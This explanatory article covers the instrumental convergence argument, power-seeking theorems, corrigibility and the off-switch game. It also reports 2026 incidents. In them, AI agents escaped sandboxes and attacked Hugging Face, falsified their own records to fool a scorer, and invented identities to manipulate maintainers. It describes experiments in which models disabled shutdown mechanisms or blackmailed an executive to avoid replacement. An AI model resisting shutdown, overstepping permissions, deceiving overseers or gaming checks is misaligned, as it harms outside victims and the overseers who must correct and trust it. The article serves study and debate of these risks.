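| **Low capability** | Robot lawnmower that cuts the grass as its owner wished | CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level |
| **High capability** | Research agent that monitors a training run as instructed | GPT-6.2 Astra, if it pursues graders' approval at the user's expense |

Faster research moves systems down the grid but does not by itself move them to the right. It also makes putting a system in the wrong column a more serious mistake. The mistake is easy to make, because a system belongs in the left column only if its tests would have exposed the difference between the intended goal and others that fit its training equally well. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have passed every test in which the coin lay at the end of the level.

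## Would a capable system resist being corrected?

An unintended goal is less dangerous if people can find it and correct it. Developers can retrain a model, and operators can switch an agent off while they look for the fault. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable system would by default try to prevent both, because it is unlikely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, after someone switches it off or gives it a different one.

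### From almost any goal to staying in operation

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk about his 2008 paper, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. He predicted that unless its makers designed it very carefully, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do so. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so letting someone turn it off would rate very badly by its own measure of success.

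The argument has three premises:

1. The system has a final goal, and how well it achieves that goal depends on what happens in the future.
2. For most such goals, staying in operation and holding resources, such as money and computing power, make success more likely.
3. A capable system recognises this and acts on it.

Bostrom calls this conclusion the instrumental convergence thesis, because agents with very different final goals would converge on some of the same instrumental ones. The argument doesn't require an agent to choose its own goals, since survival matters only as a means. This is why Bostrom is wary of Omohundro's word "drives". People have no drive to fill out tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

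Bostrom adds, however, that a software agent that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as another with the same goal keeps running. Such an agent might accept the shutdown of one copy but still resist retraining, which would replace the goal in all of them. Its willingness to be switched off therefore does not show that it would let people change its goal.

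The third premise depends on more than a system's intelligence. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, limits the claim to agents that plan and are suitably strategic. This excludes AlphaZero, which plans only board-game moves.

Omohundro defended the first premise with an argument from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for one trip after another and end up where it started, with less money. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies until it behaved as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes agents of this kind but doubts that the argument shows AI systems will become like them. An agent with circular preferences loses money only if it keeps getting chances to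 make these trips. An agent can also be perfectly consistent while caring only about finishing today's task.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the second premise into a set of theorems. In a simple example, a machine has two possible moves. One leads to shutdown, and the other to a room with three doors, each with a different outcome behind it. Counting shutdown, the machine can reach any one of four outcomes.

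Now assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four outcomes in every possible order. There are 24 orders, and shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best outcome is behind one of the doors, so the machine does best by avoiding shutdown:

share of orders that favour avoiding shutdown = 18 ÷ 24 = 3/4

With n doors the share is n ÷ (n + 1), so with 99 doors it is 99 per cent. Any four different numbers would give the same result as 1 to 4. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" goals favour an action, they mean that they take any set of values, assign it to the outcomes in every possible order, and count how many of those orders favour the action. They define power as the value a machine could achieve from a given position, averaged over a range of goals. If each outcome's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average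 and a choice among three outcomes is worth 0.75.

One of their theorems implies that agents that maximise their average reward over the long run tend to avoid any single state they could never leave, and shutdown is usually such a state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while the other moves keep thousands of possible futures open. Most ways of valuing those futures favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's actual score.

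In the theorems, a machine tends to avoid shutdown because shutdown closes off options. This tendency doesn't depend on the human instincts that some critics think people project onto machines when they expect them to protect themselves. But Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The theorems cover only optimal policies, which always make the best possible choice, in settings with a finite number of states. Real systems rarely behave optimally in complicated surroundings. Designers also try to choose good rewards, so the rewards are not arbitrary. And the theorems don't establish when a machine that keeps its own options open would take options away from people.

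Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removed the first limit by showing that similar results hold for many imperfect ways of making decisions, provided that changing the goal can change the choice. If the machine in the example makes the wrong first move one time in five, it still avoids shutdown 65 per cent of the time, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes that trained systems will tend to seek power under most reward functions, to the extent that they optimise the reward used in training. Trained systems do not always meet this condition. The CoinRun agent, for example, was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

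### Whether trained goals resemble random ones

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that counting possible goals reveals little about the goals an actual agent will have. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), he imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He could also blackmail or murder her, and each crime added to the list increases the number of possible sets of values that would lead him to choose a crime. But his preference for helping isn't luck, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random draw among all possible values. Likewise, a system whose goals come from training doesn't get them by a random draw among all possible goals.

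He also shows that the counting depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the engineers replace the shutdown state with a sealed room, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the machine can only count sheep, in one of five ways. There are now eight outcomes, three behind the doors and five in Dreamland, so by the same counting the machine should enter Dreamland voluntarily five times in eight. If this reasoning is right, engineers have an easy solution to the shutdown problem. But a sensible machine would presumably value all five ways of counting sheep about equally, in which case the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what machines will do.

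The second answer is more plausible, and it weakens the figure of three in four. A defender of the theorems can reply that a running machine's possible futures differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as whether a job gets done, while ways of counting sheep do not. That is probably true, but it is a claim about which goals machines are likely to have, and the counting was supposed to work without any such claim.

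Goals that come from training could favour staying switched on more often than random goals do. Developers increasingly train agents on long tasks, and an agent that stops halfway fails the task. Training may therefore favour agents that keep going when something gets in their way. Developers can also reward agents for stopping when asked, which would have the opposite effect. Theory can't settle which effect is stronger in a particular system, so the question needs experiments.

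Thorstad has informal evidence that language models understand more than people worried about AI once assumed. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It said it would not, because saving lives mattered more than speed. This supports Pinker's view that a capable machine would understand what people want from it, but a system can give the right answer to a moral question and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

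### When resistance is worth the risk

Fighting to stay in operation may not help a system achieve its goal, even if staying in operation would. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one because it would take too much time and he might well fail. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by gathering resources first. Thorstad adds that agents can have several goals. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

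Gallow then grants that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and works out which choices become more likely than chance. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Having more choices later often goes together with survival, as in the example with three doors, but the two can conflict. For example, a machine might have to choose between running for years in a sealed room and running for a week with access to many tools. The bias towards keeping one's desires gives an agent a reason to resist retraining.

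Tarsney defends part of the original argument. A running machine can choose to do nothing, so it has every option that shutdown would leave it, and usually others. If staying on involves no trade-off, a machine that maximises expected value never does worse by staying on, and for many goals it does better. Tarsney accepts that this is an idealisation and that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs. Resisting shutdown usually has drawbacks, since people may notice and respond.

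Suppose a machine values a finished job at 10. If it lets its operators switch it off, a person will finish the job less well, which the machine values at 6. If it resists and succeeds, it gets the full 10. If it resists and fails, the operators cancel the job, which is worth 0. Resisting pays only if

10 × chance of success > 6

so the machine needs a better than 60 per cent chance of success. If a person could do the job nearly as well, for a value of 9, it would need a better than 90 per cent chance. Operators can therefore discourage resistance by making it likely to fail, and also by making shutdown less costly to the machine's goal.

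More capable machines are more likely to succeed if they resist correction. Gallow warns against assuming that the costs of resisting fall as intelligence rises, because a cost is whatever an agent dislikes, and nobody knows what an arbitrary agent dislikes. He is right about costs, but the chance of success depends on ability and on the strength of the defences. A machine might let its operators switch it off when its chance of success is 30 per cent, then resist in pursuit of the same goal once that chance rises to 80 per cent, so its earlier cooperation would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

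Tarsney also proves that nobody can rank every pair of situations by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, with four possible outcomes, neither of the following positions gives more power to every agent. In the first, an agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one prefers the first position, because it can avoid the bad outcome with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time.

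The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that nearly every agent that maximises expected value would find this attractive, unless it already expects a very good result or would lose too much by seeking power. If AI agents instead have to operate among many strong rivals, as people and companies do today, we can predict much less about them from the thesis. Instrumental convergence is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of systems far more capable than anything that could stop them, while the behaviour of weaker systems depends more on their particular goals and risks.

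### Building a machine that accepts correction

Researchers call a system corrigible if it allows people to correct it or switch it off. A simple way to attempt this is to reward the machine for being shut down. If finishing a job scores 10 and being shut down scores 0, the designers can add a bonus of 10 whenever people switch the machine off, so that it has no reason to disable the switch. But if the job goes badly and the machine's expected score from continuing falls to 4, it has a reason to provoke a shutdown and get the 10. The bonus therefore has to match, at every moment, the machine's expected score from continuing.

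Even a perfectly matched bonus gives the machine no reason to keep the switch working. If a wire comes loose and repairing it takes any effort or resources, the machine does better by leaving it loose. Soares and colleagues studied this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues report in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that Soares and colleagues could at best make a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

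Interruptions can also distort what a machine learns. If workers stop a warehouse robot whenever it goes out in the rain, it may learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) showed that with certain learning methods, the robot learns the same behaviour it would have learned without interruptions. These methods protect the training process, but they don't give a machine that plans ahead a reason to leave its off switch alone.

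### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would benefit from having a working off switch. In their game, the machine's goal is to do what a person values, but it isn't certain what that is. It can take a proposed action at once, bypassing the person; it can wait for the person to either allow the action or switch the machine off; or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

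Suppose an agent that manages a laboratory's files is considering whether to delete some old data. It estimates a 90 per cent chance that the deletion would free up useful space, worth +10 to the laboratory, and a 10 per cent chance that it would destroy the only copy of something important, worth −20. If the person in charge always knows which is the case,

acting at once = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

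deferring = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Deferring is worth 2 more by the machine's own standard because the overseer prevents the harmful deletion and allows the useful one. The switch gives the machine information about its goal.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, they sometimes block a useful deletion and sometimes allow a harmful one:

deferring = 0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.1 × e × (−20) = 9 − 11e

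This is greater than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If the overseer is less reliable than that, the machine estimates that it would serve the laboratory better by ignoring the switch.

The limit falls quickly as the machine becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the deletion is useful, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it has no doubt, it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect overseer and loses by deferring to anyone else. A machine that became more capable could therefore become less willing to accept correction, even if its goal was to help people. Sometimes this would be right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine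 would make the same calculation and wrongly resist correction.

A constant error rate is a simplification, because people in the original model make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the overseer wrongly blocks the useful deletion 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only 2 per cent of the time, deferring is worth about 7.9 and is still the better choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original model's assumptions about beliefs and errors as typically unrealistic, and extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and errors.

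Designers can't solve the problem simply by making the machine very uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. They also assumed that the machine can learn what people value only from the overseer's decision. If the machine could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what people value, and then decide for itself.

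The most important assumption is that the machine's goal is whatever the person values. Suppose training has instead given the file agent its own goal, such as freeing as much space as possible, so that every deletion is worth +10 to it whether or not the laboratory loses data. Acting at once is then worth 10, while deferring to a perfect overseer is worth 9, because the overseer blocks one deletion in ten. The better the overseer is at catching harmful deletions, the more the agent loses by deferring. The off-switch game therefore shows what kind of goal would make a machine accept correction, but not how developers can give a machine that goal or check that they have succeeded.

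### Systems without goals of their own

Developers could also try to build capable systems that don't pursue goals. Gallow asks why an intelligent system would need desires, when most technology does its work without any. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the American engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services, each with a limited task, resources and time. A translation service, for example, receives a document, returns a translation and stops. Nothing that happens afterwards affects how well it did its job, so it gains nothing by continuing to run. Other services could do the research needed to build better ones, without any single agent that has long-term plans.

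Yoshua Bengio and colleagues went further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it. One part would produce theories about what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show how uncertain the answers are. The Scientist AI could also act as a safeguard for ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

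The main objection to both proposals is that users will build agents out of these systems. Tarsney notes that this has already happened with language models, which are not particularly agentic by themselves. Someone could likewise turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably raise a company's profits and having a program carry out each answer. The commercial motive to do so is strong, because an agent that carries out its own plans can replace paid work.

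Instrumental convergence could then reappear in the model's answers. If a user asks for the plan most likely to keep profits growing for ten years, an accurate answer might include backup copies in several countries and contracts that make the system hard to switch off, because these would make success more likely. The program carrying out the plan would resist correction, even though the model that wrote it would have no goal of its own.

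Drexler's approach allows a separate service to review plans before anyone carries them out, and Bengio's safeguard could reject dangerous steps. These checks protect people only if whoever runs the agent uses them. The makers of Conway designed agents to pay for their own survival and wanted them to need no human operator. People with such aims could run the capable model without the checks.

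## What AI agents have done outside their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of its models with several usual checks switched off, to measure the most they could do. About 700 of the agents in the test attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had not asked for this and found out a week after the attack ended.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent software with a known security flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of data, the flag, which proves that it got in. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments without direct internet access. It also meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but they all installed software from the same internal service.

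Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The makers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved in the prescribed way, and 198 have never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in the shared service and asked for ideas. Other agents found the message and replied. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For that investigation, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' actions and written reasoning.

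The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on this message board. Per task, that gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents also joined the board more often the longer OpenAI let them work.

Within about a day, agents had found ways around the restrictions on internet access. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted the credentials on the board. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds dropped other work to join. METR counted 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, and over 90 per cent of them took part.

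According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator privileges on one group of machines. They also accessed some internal data and used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, with its safeguards reduced for the test.

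### What the agents were after

METR's investigation contradicted early accounts both on whether the agents were looking for the answers and on whether they regarded this as cheating. Those accounts assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) reported in late July, a month before METR's investigation, that they had been looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets and may not have regarded this as cheating.

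Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out a general method for producing the flag of any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scoring program would check the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had not used the prescribed flaw. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting their flags. Instead, they spent days trying to fool the check they expected, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

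METR sorted the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was learning about the scoring for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's own report instead describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two accounts differ little, since the record of another agent's successful run could have served both purposes.

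The agents' reasoning also leaves little doubt that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the prescribed flaw, and many wrote that they had no permission to touch Hugging Face. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back in some way. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, another avoided restarting or deleting servers, and a third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because that would mean manipulating a real person. None of them told a human, and when METR searched about 1,300 records, it found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

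Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs so that the others could learn something about the scoring. One agent did so with a very large part of its budget unused, after others had pressed it to "sacrifice". It reasoned that its own score was probably lost anyway, because it had already seen its flag by the forbidden method. Having less to lose doesn't explain why it chose to help the others at all. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks this habit carried over to agents working on separate tasks.

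About a fifth of the agents wrote that they wanted to alter the records of their own actions, and at least 96 records, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. METR found only small trials of this kind, and the purpose it saw was always to fool the automated scorer, although agents also disguised some of the files they planted at Hugging Face as harmless tests. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

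These findings about motive are less certain than the counts of messages. The records were far too long for three people to read, so METR had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. In one case the analysis glossed over a clear deception, and a second agent that METR asked to review it suggested that it had made the behaviour sound too bad. METR saw no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out.

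### How people noticed and stopped it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the attack. Agents in training began leaving each other notes in the shared service in May, and on about 26 May an internal team saw one of them using the notes and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the service, and OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The company replaced the service with a clean copy, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were exchanging messages again the next day.

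Most of the agents coordinating the attack on Hugging Face stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the attack by shutting out the rest on 13 July. Three days later, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not know whose agent this was and had reported the intrusion to the police.

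OpenAI's monitoring raised another alarm on 19 July, when agents were moving through the company's own research systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored, and made the connection. They stopped the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and began rebuilding the affected machines. By 25 July they had halted all training and use of the research model.

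OpenAI acted within a day of learning what was happening, but by then the new message board had been running for eleven days and the attack had been over for six. This timeline fits Ritika Verma's argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

### How training rewarded the behaviour

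OpenAI afterwards searched the written reasoning from earlier training runs and found that it had been rewarding similar conduct for some time. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, but its tools couldn't set the time. It gained full control of the machine, changed the time, and also received a reward.

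Impossible tasks are especially good at teaching this. Under DeepSeek's formula (OpenAI's own method may differ), sixteen honest failures teach the model nothing. If one of the sixteen attempts succeeds by cheating, the average reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so

advantage of the cheating attempt = (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ +3.9

and each honest attempt gets about −0.26. The task can never teach the model to solve it, but it strongly reinforces the break-in. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken tasks but can't catch all of them at the scale on which it trains. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the rate at which agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways rose as training went on. Unauthorised messages between agents became no more frequent, but their content grew more serious.

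OpenAI therefore regards the incident as a failure of alignment as much as of security, CyberScoop reports. In an evaluation OpenAI built afterwards, models were more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But such tests are so large that some agents could still break out. If the rate fell from one agent in ten to one in a thousand, for example, about 20 agents would still break out in a run of 20,000. Even one could matter, since in July a single agent's message was enough to start the board that the others joined.

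### Other incidents

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes an attack similar to the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. In late May, they began making some edits under a name that looked like the administrator's. The public learned of this only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known for months.

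Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had got into the systems of real organisations during security tests, and by September it had reported four such incidents. In each, staff had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. According to Hindustan Times' summary of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its attempt, then read a person's private information. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed, and an internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping.

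These cases differ from the one at OpenAI. An agent that attacks the wrong company because its name matches the target's is pursuing the goal its operators gave it, but is mistaken about where it is. Correcting that mistake might have stopped it. The agents at OpenAI, however, recognised Hugging Face as a real company outside their task.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 actions in its own tests in which agents used or attempted social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious sequence, which Techdirt quotes from the institute's report, an agent tried to get malicious code into free software that the public uses. It researched the volunteers who maintain the project, invented several people, and used those identities to win a real maintainer's approval for its code. When someone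 questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered taking a new identity. It had also sent messages to real people, which the institute had never seen an agent do before. The institute's staff learned of this from a security alert about the agent's network traffic.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, after its working memory was reset partway through a job. The agent never ran the programs, and no email went out. OpenAI is not sure why the agent wrote them, but suspects a side effect of training that teaches models to resist prompt injection, which is text that an outsider plants to hijack an agent.

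In December 2025, researchers working on ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried without authorisation to mine cryptocurrency and open connections to outside machines. Of all the incidents, this one most resembles the resource-gathering that Omohundro predicted. It would be much stronger evidence for his argument if anyone had shown what the agents would have spent the money on.

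The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that tracks reported incidents, counted an average of 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, compared with a previous peak of 10.5 in March. Part of the increase may come from greater press attention to such incidents after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Shutdown and blackmail in the laboratory

Incidents happen under unplanned conditions, so it is hard to tell which condition affected what the agent did. Experiments can help by varying one condition at a time. Two experiments from 2025 have shaped most of the debate about whether models resist control.

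Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave AI models simple mathematics problems to solve on a computer they could operate. After the third problem, a message warned that requesting the next one would cause the computer to shut down. A model could allow the shutdown or disable the program that would carry it out. In early tests, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, and still prevented it in 7 of 100 when told to allow it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) extended the tests to newer models. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all sometimes disabled the mechanism despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, and in some conditions the rate reached 97 per cent.

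Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work at Google DeepMind, reran the original test and doubted that self-preservation explained the model's resistance to shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they point out that the model could not finish the problems if it let the machine shut down, and that it was not told which instruction mattered more. When they told the model that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. The model's reasoning also fitted this explanation, because it was about completing the problems and not about survival.

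Their result is good evidence against a drive to survive in those models, since an agent with such a drive would have had the same reason to resist under the clearer wording. It is less reassuring about control, because people often give conflicting instructions without noticing, and a system that resolves the conflict by disabling its off switch is dangerous whatever the reason. Palisade had suggested that training on mathematics and programming might reward models for getting around obstacles, which is close to what OpenAI found in its training runs a year later. Ambiguity also does not explain the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had a clear rule about what they could use, discussed it at length, and broke it. If they could not solve the task within the rule, they could have reported that.

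Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment, a model controlled a fictional company's email and had a stated aim, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models behaved harmfully when faced with only the threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their aim and the company's new direction. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

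The scenario left the models few other ways to achieve their aim, and an email about the affair made blackmail an obvious option, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a real assistant would do this. Some models also seemed to detect that the situation was contrived. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 6.5 per cent of runs when it wrote in its reasoning that it was in a test, and in 55.1 per cent when it wrote that the situation was real. This may suggest that tests understate the danger, but the researchers did not assign runs to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

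Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise this line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*, comparing it to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers were quick to see human abilities in their animals, relied on striking anecdotes, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. Film of one chimpanzee, Nim, later showed that he was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in studies of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's. They want researchers to state in advance what would count as scheming, include proper control conditions, and avoid describing a model's output in words that assume it has motives.

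Some of these criticisms apply to the July incident. Words such as "excitement" and "altruism" in METR's report describe text the agents wrote, and nobody ran the same agents with solvable tasks or without the message board. But the complaint about anecdotes is weaker here because hundreds of agents did the same thing over several days and damaged real systems. OpenAI also later ran a comparison with the kind of control the critics asked for, in which different instructions and software cut the behaviour more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on circumstances.

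The issue persists in newer models. Rudaw reports that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, in its preliminary report of July 2026, noted laboratory cases in which systems had overridden their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

### The cases side by side

The table uses Stix and colleagues' categories for how much control people lost. The attack on Hugging Face fits these categories poorly because people took days to notice it but then ended it quickly.

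| Case | Did people set the task? | Goal that guided the harmful behaviour | Degree of loss of control | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Unintended: pass the scoring by any means | Probably a deviation, though it went unnoticed for days | Access ended, but agents had already copied private data |
| Anthropic's tests with a live connection | Yes | Mostly assigned, with real targets in place of fictional ones | Deviation | Not fully, since models had read private data |
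| AI Security Institute's fake identities | Yes | Unintended: complete the task by deceiving outsiders | Deviation | The agent's activity came to light, but it had already contacted real people |
| OpenAI's email programs, November | Yes | Unclear | None in practice, as they never ran | Nothing to reverse |
| Palisade's shutdown tests | Yes | Assigned: finish the problems | Lost only inside the test | Yes |
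| Anthropic's blackmail tests | Yes | Assigned aim, sometimes avoiding replacement | None outside the simulation | Yes |

People set the task in every case, and no AI clearly chose its own goal. The blackmail tests come closest, because some models resisted being replaced even when nothing else conflicted with their goal. But they could have been trying to stay in service to achieve that goal, or playing a role learned from stories about threatened machines.

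### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Stuart Russell said at a conference in November that "we are already seeing significant loss of control events", and that OpenAI had lost a large part of its own computing infrastructure to its agents. He expects similar events outside computer networks, for instance in financial markets.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, treats the July attack as a warning of where this could lead. Its September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, relied on the companies' disclosures and METR's work. Much like the European code, it defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says three conditions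 came together that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat that uncertainty as a reason to think systems will stay controllable.

By the panel's definition, Russell is right that OpenAI lost control of the agents in July. OpenAI could neither direct nor constrain them, and although it could have stopped them at any time, it did not know that it needed to. The loss of control was limited in time and place, and much less serious than having machines that nobody can switch off.

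Glyn Moody of Techdirt, who takes the opposing view, calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides the issues that matter. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) similarly object that the panel's brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglects the ordinary remedy of holding companies liable. Plenty of evidence supports them. OpenAI trained a model for persistence, set it tasks that could not be solved, let thousands of agents share one service, switched off safeguards, and restarted the test after its staff had twice traced trouble to the same agents.

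Yet poor barriers explain only why the attack succeeded, not why hundreds of agents attempted it. The agents also had to find security flaws that nobody had known about, so the barriers were not simply open. The events of July are a reason to want both better corporate oversight, to address the poor barriers, and better training, to address the agents' willingness to attack.

Much of the dispute disappears if one separates loss of control from motive. Hindustan Times quotes Russell as saying that people asked the agents to do well on an exam, and that the agents stole information from another company to do so. His opponents could accept that explanation. Like Wiener in 1960, he can describe a loss of control without assuming that the machines have a hidden will. The word "rogue" also suggests that an agent has turned against its makers to pursue its own plans, which the evidence does not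 support. But saying that the agents only sought high scores does not explain why some gave up their own runs to help others, unless the habit of cooperating had become something they pursued regardless of their own scores.

The panel's press release warns that current training methods "can lead agents to adopt goals of their own", which suggests that agents choose those goals. But the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, says only that the agents pursued a goal that developers had not assigned. OpenAI's account of its training shows how the agents could have acquired such an unintended goal without choosing it.

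### What would show a lasting goal

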